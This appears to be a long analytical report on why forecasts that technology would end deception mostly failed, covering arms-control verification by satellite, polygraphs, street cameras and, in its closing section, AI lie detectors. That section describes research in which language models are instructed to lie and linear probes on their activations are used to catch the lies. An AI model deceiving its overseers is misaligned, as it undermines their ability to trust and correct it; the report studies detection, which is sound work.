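The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify compliance, because many of the missiles travelled on trucks that could be hidden in a garage or a forest, and under a total ban even a small hidden stock would be a violation.

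The two governments therefore exchanged lists of their missiles and the sites where they kept them, and sent inspectors to confirm the numbers and watch the missiles' destruction. After that, inspectors could name a listed site at short notice, and the hosts had to take them there within nine hours. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a very similar-looking first stage. So American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what came out of its gate, using X-ray equipment for the larger containers. Soviet inspectors did a similar job at a plant in Utah. The treaty also let each side ask the other, six times a year, to open the roofs of its shelters for mobile long-range missiles and display the missiles to satellites.

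The American government had asked for inspections almost anywhere, partly because it expected Moscow to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government seemed ready to accept, American intelligence agencies and arms companies realised that Soviet officials could also visit secret American sites, and Washington narrowed its demand.

Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. It closely resembled a legal missile, and a photograph can't show how far a missile can fly. According to American officials, Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed, and at short range from a mobile one, so that neither kind of test looked illegal. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

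Eisenhower's forecast was partly right. Observation calmed a dangerous fear in 1961 and made arms limits possible from 1972, but it took much longer than he had hoped and worked only for some weapons.

### What satellites missed

In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The US ambassador showed a picture to officials in Delhi, and India put the test off. Satellite monitoring had succeeded, but India had also learned what the satellites could detect.

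When India prepared again for a nuclear test in 1998, army engineers worked mostly at night and put their vehicles back in the same places before dawn, so that the site would look unchanged. They covered excavations with netting, and the scientists wore army uniforms. India exploded three nuclear devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May. American intelligence had no warning. An official inquiry under Admiral David Jeremiah put much of the blame on people, because analysts had assumed that India's new government would not keep its campaign promise on nuclear weapons, and too few of them were studying the pictures. India had signed no agreement with the United States that barred it from hiding the work.

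Soviet biological weapons were a harder problem, because satellites could not identify them. From above, a factory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the missile agreements. It banned a whole class of weapons but had no provision for inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

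In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory but could not prove it. The evidence came from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, a director in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. In 1994 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

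### The end of surprise

Commercial satellites revived the older and larger hope that nobody would be able to hide an army. In "The Age of Transparency", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2016, Sean Larkin, a US Air Force colonel, forecast that commercial satellites would photograph the whole globe every day within a decade and that governments would find it much harder to hide what they did. Others have gone further. After the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Middle East Forum's *The Glass Battlefield* announced that commercial imagery had "irrevocably" changed how much everyone could see in a war. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* describes the expected end point, the "GEOINT singularity", when anyone will be able to watch the world change in real time. (GEOINT is military shorthand for intelligence from maps and images.)

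Daily satellite photography became available when forecast. Planet Labs, an American company with about 200 satellites, can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day.

For months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers published satellite pictures of Russian troops and field hospitals near the border. When Moscow announced on 15 February that some units were going home, new pictures showed others still arriving. The American government warned publicly that an invasion was coming. Yet French and German officials doubted it until the last days, and Ukraine's president urged people to stay calm. They had seen the same forces as everyone else but disagreed about what Russia's president would do with them. Florini had described this gap between behaviour and intent in 1998.

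In August 2024 thousands of Ukrainian soldiers crossed into Russia's Kursk region and surprised the defenders, even though satellites and drones were watching the front constantly. Ukraine had moved the units forward under the pretext of exercises and defensive duties, and told many of the soldiers their target only shortly before the attack. In May it had also announced that several unnamed satellite companies would limit the distribution of images of its territory. It is not publicly known whether this helped, and Russia has its own satellites. Captured documents later reported by the *Guardian* suggest that Russian commanders had warned for months of an attack in the area, so the surprise was again partly a failure to act on a warning.

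Armies also put decoys in view of the cameras. According to Scientific American, both sides in Ukraine have used inflatable and wooden tanks, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on its runways.

### The Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. Reporters used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the school, and videos to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. A US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

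Planet then restricted access to its images in three steps within a month, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). On 6 March it began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it indefinitely stopped supplying images of the region and told customers that the government had asked all providers to do the same. Vantor, a competitor, was also restricting access but told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own policy (both accounts are in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Shakil, 2026).

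American law has let the government order companies to restrict satellite imagery since 1992, but it has never formally used the power. In 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the one commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. In 2026 at least one company, Planet, restricted its imagery at the government's request. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) notes that the government is the companies' largest customer.

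Officials worried that Iran would use the pictures to target American troops. This was reasonable, but CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, argued that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem and suspected that the indefinite ban had more to do with embarrassing revelations. But in September American officials said Iran had obtained Chinese images of a base in Jordan before and after an attack there that killed three US soldiers, according to i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026).

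The ban did not keep the damage to American bases secret either. The *Washington Post* collected 128 satellite images that Iranian media had published, and checked 109 of them against pictures from a European public satellite programme, so it did not have to take Iran's word for those. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the newspaper found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. But the European pictures are much less sharp, and the work appeared in May, more than two months into the war. Planet began to restore access in July and had only partly done so by November.

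Larkin was partly right. Governments find it harder to hide large military movements and damage for long. But they can still surprise each other, and one government's request to a few companies was enough to deprive journalists of their best pictures when they most needed them.

### Why rivals agreed to be watched

In 1972 the Soviet Union accepted the inspection from above that it had refused in 1955, mainly because it had become stronger. When it had only a handful of missiles, secrecy made it look more powerful than it was. By 1972 it had more ICBM launchers than the United States, which had 1,054, and an accurate count would no longer reveal weakness. Both governments also wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences. A country that keeps to a limit benefits if its rival can see that it does, because otherwise the rival may arm for the worst case, as the US Air Force wanted to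 do in 1960.

Arms control could also work even if satellites missed some weapons, whereas an agency looking for spies fails if it misses one. A few extra silos would not have mattered much to a country already facing a thousand missiles, so a cheat would have had to hide dozens to gain a real advantage. If satellites had only a one in ten chance of spotting each hidden silo, and those chances were independent, the probability of hiding all 50 of a group of 50 would be 0.9^50, or about one in 200. The chances would not be fully independent, since a disguise that worked once might work every time. Even so, weak detection can be enough when cheating has to be large, which is why it helps to limit things that are big, few and slow to build. Proposals to verify AI agreements often start with large data centres for the same reason.

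Satellite monitoring became a system of verification because both sides consented to it. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent that each side accepts the other's satellites and does not interfere with them. Concealment was itself a violation, so a camouflage net over a silo was evidence of cheating, which it was not at Pokhran, where no such agreement applied.

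Either side could withdraw its consent, though. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty banned. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Better satellites may make the next agreement harder to reach. Igor Morić, a Princeton researcher interviewed by Scientific American, favours using them to count missiles under future treaties. But he warns that a country which always knows where its rival's mobile launchers are could hope to destroy them all in a first strike. A government may want its rival to know how many missiles it has, but not where they are at any given moment.

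## Why the forecasts failed

Satellites could verify the number of Soviet missile silos because they met all five conditions on the checklist. No other technology in the table below met all five for the deception its promoters had in mind. "Held" means that the technology mostly met the condition, "weak" that it did so only sometimes, and "broke" that failing this condition was enough to make the forecast wrong. The grades are judgements, and several are debatable.

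| Case | 1. Captures a signal | 2. Signal tracks the truth | 3. Record reaches someone independent | 4. That person reads it rightly and acts | 5. Deceivers can't cheaply change method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, screening staff | held | broke | held | weak | weak |
| Street cameras | weak | held | held | broke | held |
| Police body cameras | held | held | broke | broke | weak |
| Internet, against censorship | held | weak | weak | broke | broke |
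| Leaks of state secrets | held | held | held | weak | weak |
| Social media, real names | held | broke | weak | weak | weak |
| Blockchains, goods and land | held | broke | held | untested | untested |
| Satellites, missile silos | held | held | held | held | held |
| Satellites, troops and weapons tests | held | weak | weak | weak | weak |

The polygraph failed mainly because its signal was unreliable, and street cameras mainly because nobody was watching. The other failures had more than one cause. Police control of body-camera film, false entries on blockchains, and the ability of censors and trolls to adapt to the internet and social media each explain only part of what went wrong. Derek Chauvin's supervisors had the film of him kneeling on people's necks and cleared him, so lack of access was only part of the problem with body cameras. When Chen and Yang gave students in Beijing a way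 round the firewall, almost none of them used it to read blocked news, so the internet forecast would have been doubtful even if the censors had never adapted. Russians posing as Americans on Facebook could get round its real-name rule from the start by using false names.

Blockchains also show that the checklist leaves out whether people will use the device. Rival shipping lines had reasons to stay off a platform that Maersk partly owned, and the blockchain land registry in Honduras stalled before it could protect anyone's title.

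### Adaptation

The first explanation people usually give is that those with something to hide adapt, and there are good examples of this. Bar owners began using zappers to hide sales when tills went electronic. Indian engineers hid their nuclear test preparations in 1998 because they had learned in 1995 what a satellite could see. *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking off the Shoe*, by the sociologist Gary Marx, takes its title from a trick for beating the polygraph. The subject hides a tack in a shoe and steps on it during the control questions, to make the reaction to them look stronger than the reaction to questions about the crime. The examiner can respond by making people take off their shoes.

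Most of the failures happened without deceivers having to adapt to the technology. The polygraph did badly in the National Research Council's figures, even though those figures assumed that nobody was trying to beat the test. A skipper can enter a false catch on a blockchain without first learning how to get around the system.

Street cameras are the best test, because critics predicted that crime would move and researchers went looking for it. They found displacement in only six of 50 studies. Waples, Gill and Fisher (2009), in *Does CCTV displace crime?*, mapped crime around the schemes in a national evaluation and also detected displacement infrequently. Where they did find it, the clearest cases were inside the areas that the cameras were meant to cover. A 2017 review of seven studies with unusually strong designs, which the POP Center lists, mostly found none either. (That review found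 crime falling in streets and underground stations and not in car parks, the reverse of the usual result, so where cameras work is less settled than whether they displace crime.)

Other kinds of crime prevention have a similar record. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where researchers had checked for it, and benefits spreading to nearby places in 27 percent. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* tested whether offenders had moved further away than researchers looked, using 43 studies of programmes that covered medium-sized or large areas. It found that displacement was uncommon there too, though it covered crime control in general and not cameras in particular.

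Casual thieves are probably less determined than governments or organised criminals. A man who tries car doors on his way home may give up when he notices a camera. A government with a nuclear programme, or a gang with $6 billion to launder, has a very strong reason to find another method, and the staff and time to do it. Adaptation therefore explains the failures involving states and organised criminals much better than it explains the others.

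### A forecast that expected an arms race

Few of the forecasters allowed for adaptation. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Deb Roy, a media researcher and Twitter's chief media scientist, based their whole forecast on it in their 2015 Scientific American article *How Digital Transparency Became a Force of Nature*.

Dennett and Roy began with the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms more than half a billion years ago. The zoologist Andrew Parker had proposed that the sea suddenly became clearer, which made eyes useful. Predators could then find prey at a distance, prey could see them coming, and claws, shells and camouflage evolved in response. Dennett and Roy thought that digital media were having the same effect on armies, churches, banks and governments, all of which had developed when secrets were easy to keep, and that those that couldn't adjust would die out.

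Dennett and Roy's argument was more careful than their essay's subtitle, according to which no secret was safe. They wrote that organisations need some secrets; schools, for example, need to keep examination papers from students. They expected companies to change fastest, because customers can leave, and states to change slowest, because they have few competitors. They also predicted masses of misinformation, which they called "chaff" after the metal scraps that aircraft drop to confuse radar. Better search engines would soon detect it, they thought, and more convincing chaff would follow.

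Dennett and Roy's best prediction was chaff, although it was already in use. By 2013 officials in Zhanggong were flooding Chinese websites with cheerful posts, and the Internet Research Agency was operating in St Petersburg. Search engines did less well than Dennett and Roy hoped, and Facebook took ten months after the 2016 election to disclose the Russian accounts. Their commercial forecasts have held up badly. They wrote that pouring money into marketing mediocre products "no longer works", which most advertisers would dispute. They also suggested that large organisations might become "too big to succeed", but the biggest technology companies have since grown much larger. On the scale used for the other forecasts, Dennett and Roy were partly right.

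The analogy with the Cambrian also has a weakness, because no animal then could switch off the light, whereas Planet stopped supplying satellite pictures of the Gulf when the American government asked it to.

### Resistance and new openings for liars

Institutional resistance explains the failure of the forecast about body cameras better than it explains the other failures. *Opposing surveillance* describes five methods that police regularly use when an arrest might cause outrage. They make the arrest out of public view if they can, disparage the person arrested, say that the force was necessary, direct complaints to official bodies that almost always side with them, and threaten complainants with charges. In March 1991, Los Angeles officers struck Rodney King more than 50 times with metal batons. The beating became widely known because George Holliday, who lived nearby, filmed it on his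 new video camera. The police couldn't hide the beating after that, but they could still use the other methods, and the following year a jury acquitted four officers on nearly every charge. Two of them later went to prison after a federal trial.

Institutions were enthusiastic about street cameras and the polygraph. British councils competed for grants to buy cameras, and the US Department of Energy continued polygraph tests despite protests from its own scientists. Organisations tend to welcome devices that watch other people and resist devices that watch them. Marx adds that one level of government may resist another, as New York's police did when they withheld film from the city's own complaints board. The Soviet Union also fits the pattern, since it refused aerial inspection until an accurate count would no longer embarrass it.

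Some of the technologies also gave liars new openings. South Korea's identity checks encouraged websites to store the numbers that a thief needed to pass the checks as someone else. OneCoin used the reputation of blockchains to sell imaginary coins. This happened most with technologies that let people publish as well as record. Street cameras and satellites only record, and they have given deceivers little beyond a reason to build decoys, which armies were doing long before. Body cameras are somewhere in between, because New York's officers could watch the footage before giving their account. With the polygraph, the deception came mainly from examiners, such as Keeler, who used marked cards.

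### Too much to watch and too little to find

Too little attention is the obvious explanation for an unstaffed control room with 100 screens, and it also fits the 1998 Indian tests, when too few American analysts were studying the pictures. Software could help with both. It would help less where the internet forecast failed, because the students in Beijing lacked interest. Attention wasn't the problem in February 2022, when Paris, Berlin and Washington drew different conclusions from the same pictures of Russian troops.

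Low base rates explain the polygraph's poor showing in the Council's example of ten spies among 10,000 employees. The same arithmetic gives the accuracy that a test needs for any share of liars. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of liars, and its users want at least half of the people it flags to be lying. Let b be the share of liars and f the share of honest people whom the test wrongly flags. The flagged liars make up 0.8 × b of the population and the flagged honest people f × (1 − b), so the users need

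f ≤ 0.8 × b / (1 − b)

If one person in ten is lying, screeners can tolerate wrongly flagging about 9 percent of honest people. If one in 1,000 is lying, as in the spy example, they can tolerate only 0.08 percent, and no lie detector has an error rate near that low. Rarity does not explain the failure of body cameras, because investigators already know which killing they want to see. It mattered little for silos, because there were many of them and analysts could check a doubtful one against the next month's photographs. It also does not explain the polygraph's result on Floyd Fay, who was a suspect in an ordinary murder case.

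### Promoters

Marston, Keeler and Farwell all stood to gain if people believed in their machines. Politicians could gain too. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) quotes two criminologists, Painter and Tilley, who in 1999 attributed the growth of British CCTV to its "surface plausibility" and to officials' wish to be "seen to be doing something". The Police Foundation (2017), a British think tank, blamed an "arms race" between parties afraid of looking weak on crime and terrorism, and said businesses were quick to respond. It reported that commercial operators ran 98 percent of the country's cameras.

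Forecasters also risk little by exaggerating. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked at the best-known long-range forecasting studies, and it seems that nobody involved in the original work had ever checked how the forecasts turned out.

Still, many of the wrong forecasts came from people with nothing to sell. By 1989 most people who thought about it believed that computer networks would weaken dictators, and few of them sold networking equipment. Rosenfeld doubted a competitor's claims about brain fingerprinting, then made an overconfident forecast of his own. A promoter's interest also explains only why a forecast was exaggerated, not why the technology fell short. If Marston had claimed modest accuracy for the polygraph, it would have worked just as well, and he would have been right.

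### Who saw it coming

Contemporaries described the problems behind most of these failures in advance. Shepard explained in 1917 why Marston's test wouldn't work on individuals. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen explained in 1955 how low base rates undermine psychological tests, more than 40 years before the Energy Department scheduled polygraphs for hundreds of scientists. Groombridge and Murji doubted the case for street cameras in 1994. Piza and colleagues recall that the criminologist Ken Pease asked in 1999 where rigorous standards had gone in the "headlong rush" to install cameras.

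Some people saw the obstacles early. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, supported body cameras in October 2013, but only with rules that stopped officers from choosing what to record and settled who could see the footage. Mark Poster expected companies and states to shape the internet. In 2009 the writer Evgeny Morozov pointed out that Iran's police could use social media to find protesters. The letter to *The Economist* about what the blockchain had been designed to do was written one day after the cover story appeared.

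We should be careful about crediting doubters, because we can always find some once we know how things turned out, and doubters are often wrong. According to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but mobile phones succeeded beyond what even some of their promoters expected, and Ken Olsen, who ran the computer maker DEC, underestimated computers. Shepard and the letter-writer are impressive because they gave a specific reason that anyone could have checked at the time.

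Some failures were easier to foresee than others, depending on which condition was not met. Laboratory tests can show whether a signal tracks the truth, and simple arithmetic reveals the base-rate problem, so people could have foreseen the failures of the polygraph and the blockchain. They could also have asked who would hold the police film and who would have to act on it. It was much harder to guess what deceivers would invent, such as the Chinese officials' fabricated posts.

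Brin pictured people using a camera in a bar to check whether a date had arrived, but by 2013, according to a post on The Society Pages, people were announcing such things themselves. The post criticized him for assuming that existing trends would "continue to march on unchecked".

### How old technology forecasts have fared

Several researchers have scored large sets of old forecasts, and the forecasts did better than this report so far might suggest. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each one and judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right. Albright's explanation is that these technologies were already getting steadily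 better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could follow the trend.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of such estimates. Muehlhauser (2016) says in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that, on the most natural reading, this makes them hugely overconfident. Their worst guesses included human hibernation for months at a time.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology averaged 0.87, and those about physical equipment, such as guns, vehicles and armour, averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95.

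Kott and Perconti made the test harder by removing the forecasters' caveats, but their scoring was generous in some ways. They counted a technology as having arrived if a working version had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in experimental use in any developed country. They deliberately left out adoption and impact, because these depend on markets and wars as well as engineering. They also didn't study technologies that nobody had forecast, and called this a serious limitation.

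*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) was stricter about dates. It checked 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and counted a ten-year forecast as a success only if the event happened within three years of the predicted date. About 37 percent of the technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 41 percent of the population forecasts and 18 percent of the economic ones. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those that relied on expert opinion 16 percent, though nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. The rules in these studies differ too much for the 76 percent and 37 percent figures to be comparable.

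Little in the three studies applies to predictions that lying will end, because they examined forecasts that a device would exist or that a number such as population would reach a certain level. Predicting the end of lying means predicting how people will behave once the device exists. Mullins sorted forecasts into six subjects, none of which was the social effects of an invention.

The closest study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), compared Americans' predictions from those years, when the psychometer and the polygraph were new, with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists in a field did no better than anyone else.

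Most of these forecasts were right about the technology but wrong, or partly wrong, about what people would do once it arrived. Brin was right that cameras would become tiny and cheap, Clinton's figure for Chinese internet users was close, and the daily photographs of the globe that Larkin predicted arrived on time. The lie detector is the exception, since nobody has built the accurate machine that Marston and Rosenfeld had in mind.

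Forecasters still concentrate on when a technology will arrive, which is easier to predict than how people will use it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), most methods for forecasting AI that could match people across most tasks predict when someone will demonstrate the capability, and fewer address its use or its effects on society. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes simulating future technologies in behavioural experiments and recording how volunteers respond, and notes that this remains uncommon. It would be hard to reproduce a determined opponent in such experiments, but they could have shown cheaply that people with free access to foreign news mostly don't read it.

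### Is "failed" too harsh?

"Failed" here describes the forecasts, not the technologies, which did make some deception riskier. That was their promoters' real achievement. A thief in a car park with cameras takes more of a risk than he used to, and a Russian brigade can no longer drive a missile launcher through a Ukrainian town without the chance that somebody will film it. This is why Maclean, Kedzie, Eisenhower and Larkin are graded as partly right.

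The objection also leaves out the lies that became easier to tell. Posing as an American used to take a trained spy with forged papers, and now it takes an email address. It has generally become harder to lie about what happened in a public place but easier to lie about who is speaking. Nobody has measured whether the total number of lies went up or down.

A reader of The Society Pages' post on Brin offered a different defence, that Brin had "just underestimated the time it would take". Anyone can say this about any forecast that hasn't come true yet, and after another 13 years street crime still exists.

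The complaint that these cases were picked because they failed is harder to answer. The sample can't give a failure rate, but comparing causes doesn't require a random sample. It requires successes as well as failures, and silos, car parks, tax recorders and the ownership of bitcoins provide several.

DNA profiling, which Alec Jeffreys developed in England in 1984, meets all five conditions for a question such as who fathered a child. It has cleared hundreds of wrongly convicted Americans, some of whom had confessed to crimes they didn't commit. Breath tests can similarly show that a driver who denies drinking is lying. Histories of promises to end lying leave out both successes, probably because few people promoted either one that way. Both detect a physical trace that doesn't depend on what the suspect is thinking, and a court or a police officer is waiting for the result. But they answer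 only narrow questions, so a DNA match can show whose blood is on a knife but not how it got there.

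## AI lie detectors for people and for AI systems

Engineers are building AI lie detectors for people and for AI models. Like Marston, they are trying to solve the harder problem of telling whether speakers believe what they say.

In October 2018 the European Commission promoted iBorderCtrl, a research project it had funded, as a "smart lie-detection system" for the European Union's busy borders. In 2024, the year in which Halperin had set his infallible lie detector, *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) asked readers to imagine that everyone had "superhuman" lie detection. In this imagined world, web browsers screen social media posts for lies, programs check CVs, and video-call software warns negotiators when the other side seems insincere. The team of economists and psychologists gave no date and worried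 about the consequences. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the company aimed to have tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems", and he hoped eventually for a kind of brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie.

### Lies about the weekend

People are poor lie detectors. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

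The 2024 team wanted to know what would happen if ordinary people had a program that detected lies better than they could. They asked 986 people to describe a real plan for the next weekend and then a false one. Writers earned £2 if a reader believed the false plan. The team discarded poor answers and used the remaining 1,536 statements to train BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to tell true statements from false ones. They always tested it on statements that were not in its training data.

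Another 2,040 people then each judged one statement and earned a 50 pence bonus if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that calling a statement a lie could cost its writer the bonus. The team randomly assigned the judges to see no verdict from the program, see its verdict automatically, or have the option to buy its verdict for 5 pence.

| | Judgments that were correct | Statements called lies |
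|---|---|---|
| Judges without the program | 46% | 19% |
| Judges who always saw its verdict | 56% | 30% |
| Judges who could buy its verdict | 51% | 32% |
| The program alone | 67% | 64% |

Only 31 percent of the people who could buy the lie-detection program's verdict did so. The buyers called 58 percent of statements lies, about three times the usual rate. When the program's verdict was "lie", 85 percent of the buyers called the statement a lie, compared with 40 percent of the people who saw the same verdict without asking for it.

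The buyers probably made so many more accusations because of the verdict, not because suspicious people are more likely to buy lie detectors. The team tested this with a fourth group, whose members could ask for the verdict but then learned that it was unavailable. Those who had asked made accusations 28 percent of the time and the rest 21 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a program lets people pass on responsibility for calling someone a liar, although the buyers also tended to think the program was more accurate than they were.

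The program caught 81 percent of the lies but recognised only 53 percent of the true statements, so it made many false accusations. In the experiment, 63 percent of its accusations were right because half of the statements were lies. If only one in ten statements had been a lie, about 16 percent of its accusations would have been right. Nils Köbis, one of the researchers, told Advanced Science News (*AI lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations, study finds*) that hype about AI could make people rely on such programs "even when it doesn't work that well".

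This was one experiment with low stakes, one price and one kind of lie, so it can't show what would happen over years as people got used to the program or learned to distrust it.

### Larger models, new topics and new speakers

In 2025 the communication researchers David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published 12 experiments in which general-purpose models much larger than BERT judged whether people in recordings were lying. In the best-known result, the models caught 85.8 percent of the lies but recognised only 19.5 percent of the true statements. With equal numbers of each, that is about 53 percent correct, which is no better than people do. Unlike people, who believe too readily, these models accused too readily. When the statements were about the speakers' friends rather than answers to an interrogator, the models became too trusting.

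Researchers get better results when they train a model specifically to detect lies, provided they test it on lies similar to those in its training. In 2023 Riccardo Loconte and colleagues trained another Google language model on written opinions, memories and plans. It was right nearly 80 percent of the time when trained on all three, but did little better than guessing when trained on two and tested on the third. It had apparently learned how people lie about a particular subject in a particular kind of study.

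New speakers cause a similar problem. Many programs that look for lies in video have used 121 courtroom clips of only 56 speakers, which researchers at the University of Michigan collected in 2015. If the same defendant appears in both the training clips and the test clips, a program can score well by recognising the face. The researchers also had to label some clips as truthful or deceptive based on verdicts, which can be wrong, as Floyd Fay's was.

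Today's models are much more capable, and they would probably do better at catching lies that contradict something else they can read. But a short, consistent statement about next weekend may contain no evidence of whether it is true, in which case a better model couldn't tell either.

### The animated border guard

iBorderCtrl ran from 2016 to 2019 on about €4.5 million of EU money, with trials planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before setting out, a traveller sat in front of a webcam while an animated border guard asked questions, such as what was in the suitcase. Software measured small movements of the face and scored each answer for deceit. A human guard at the crossing received the result and could decide to check the traveller more thoroughly.

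The developers had tested the lie detector on 32 volunteers and reported an accuracy of about 76 percent, which they hoped to raise to 85. Even at 85 percent, the system would wrongly flag about 15 of every 100 honest travellers if it were equally accurate for honest and lying travellers. Nearly all travellers are honest, so most alarms would be false, as in the example of the ten spies.

In 2019 a journalist working for *The Intercept*, an American news site, tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered all 16 questions truthfully, but it marked four answers as false. The system did not show travellers their results, so *The Intercept* got hers through a request under European privacy law.

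Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, went to court for iBorderCtrl's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency that had funded the project refused to release much of the material, partly to protect the commercial interests of the companies involved, and Breyer lost his final appeal in September 2023. No EU country has adopted the system for routine use, so the forecast of a smart lie detector at the border has failed. Aaron Elkins, one of the developers of an American lie-detection kiosk called AVATAR, told CNBC in 2018 that it was usually right 60 to 75 percent of the time.

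The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates border lie detectors but does not ban them. It lists "polygraphs or similar tools" used by police, border and asylum authorities as high-risk systems. Their developers must test them for accuracy, keep records and make sure that a person can overrule them. The act forbids employers and schools to use AI that infers emotions or intentions from faces, voices or other bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend that ban to border guards and the police, but the member states' governments did not accept this.

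The result resembles the American polygraph law of 1988, which also restricted employers more than the government. Authorities must register their high-risk border systems in a non-public section of an EU database. The act's ban also doesn't cover programs that judge only written words, like the one in the weekend experiment. Von Schenk and colleagues note that the EU's border agency, Frontex, has run pilot tests of algorithms on asylum seekers, and they fear that organisations will use lie detectors first on outsiders and later on their own staff.

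### Why a model may be easier to test

Brain scans give only a rough picture of what a person's brain is doing, but an AI model's developer can record every intermediate result as the model produces each word. The developer can also ask the same question a thousand times from exactly the same starting point, or change one word and ask again, and the model will not remember the earlier attempts. Researchers can instruct or train a model to give false answers, whereas polygraph researchers working on real crimes often could not find out who had lied.

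Repeating a test reduces random errors. If a test is wrong 20 percent of the time and its errors are independent, taking the majority verdict of 11 runs cuts the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1 percent. Researchers can't do this with a polygraph, because the subject gets tired, bored or more frightened. Repetition also doesn't fix errors that have a constant cause, so a detector that reacts to the wording of an answer will make the same mistake all 11 times.

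Lying is also harder to define for AI models than for people, because a lie requires a belief and researchers don't agree on what it means for a model to have one. Most use a practical definition in which a model lies when it contradicts the answers it consistently gives without pressure.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The detector that takes the least computation is a linear probe. It uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes from the text so far at each step.

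1. Researchers collect true answers that the model gave when told to be honest, and false ones that it gave when told to lie.
2. They record the activations at one point inside the model for each answer, and average them over the words of the answer. Call the resulting list z.
3. They subtract the average list for the honest answers from the average list for the lies. Call the difference d.
4. For a new answer, they multiply each number in z by the matching number in d and add up the products. The higher the total, the more the answer resembles the lies.
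5. They choose a threshold, usually so that the probe flags only 1 percent of the model's ordinary answers.

In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that such a probe caught at least 96 percent of a model's deceptive answers at that threshold. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found and corrected a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. With the corrected code, the probe caught 73 percent.

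That is still a useful rate, and some other results are encouraging. Cooney and colleagues told 31 models of very different sizes to lie about trivia questions they could answer correctly. All four detectors the researchers tried did better on the more capable models. The forecasters could reasonably take this as a sign that lies will become easier to detect as AI improves.

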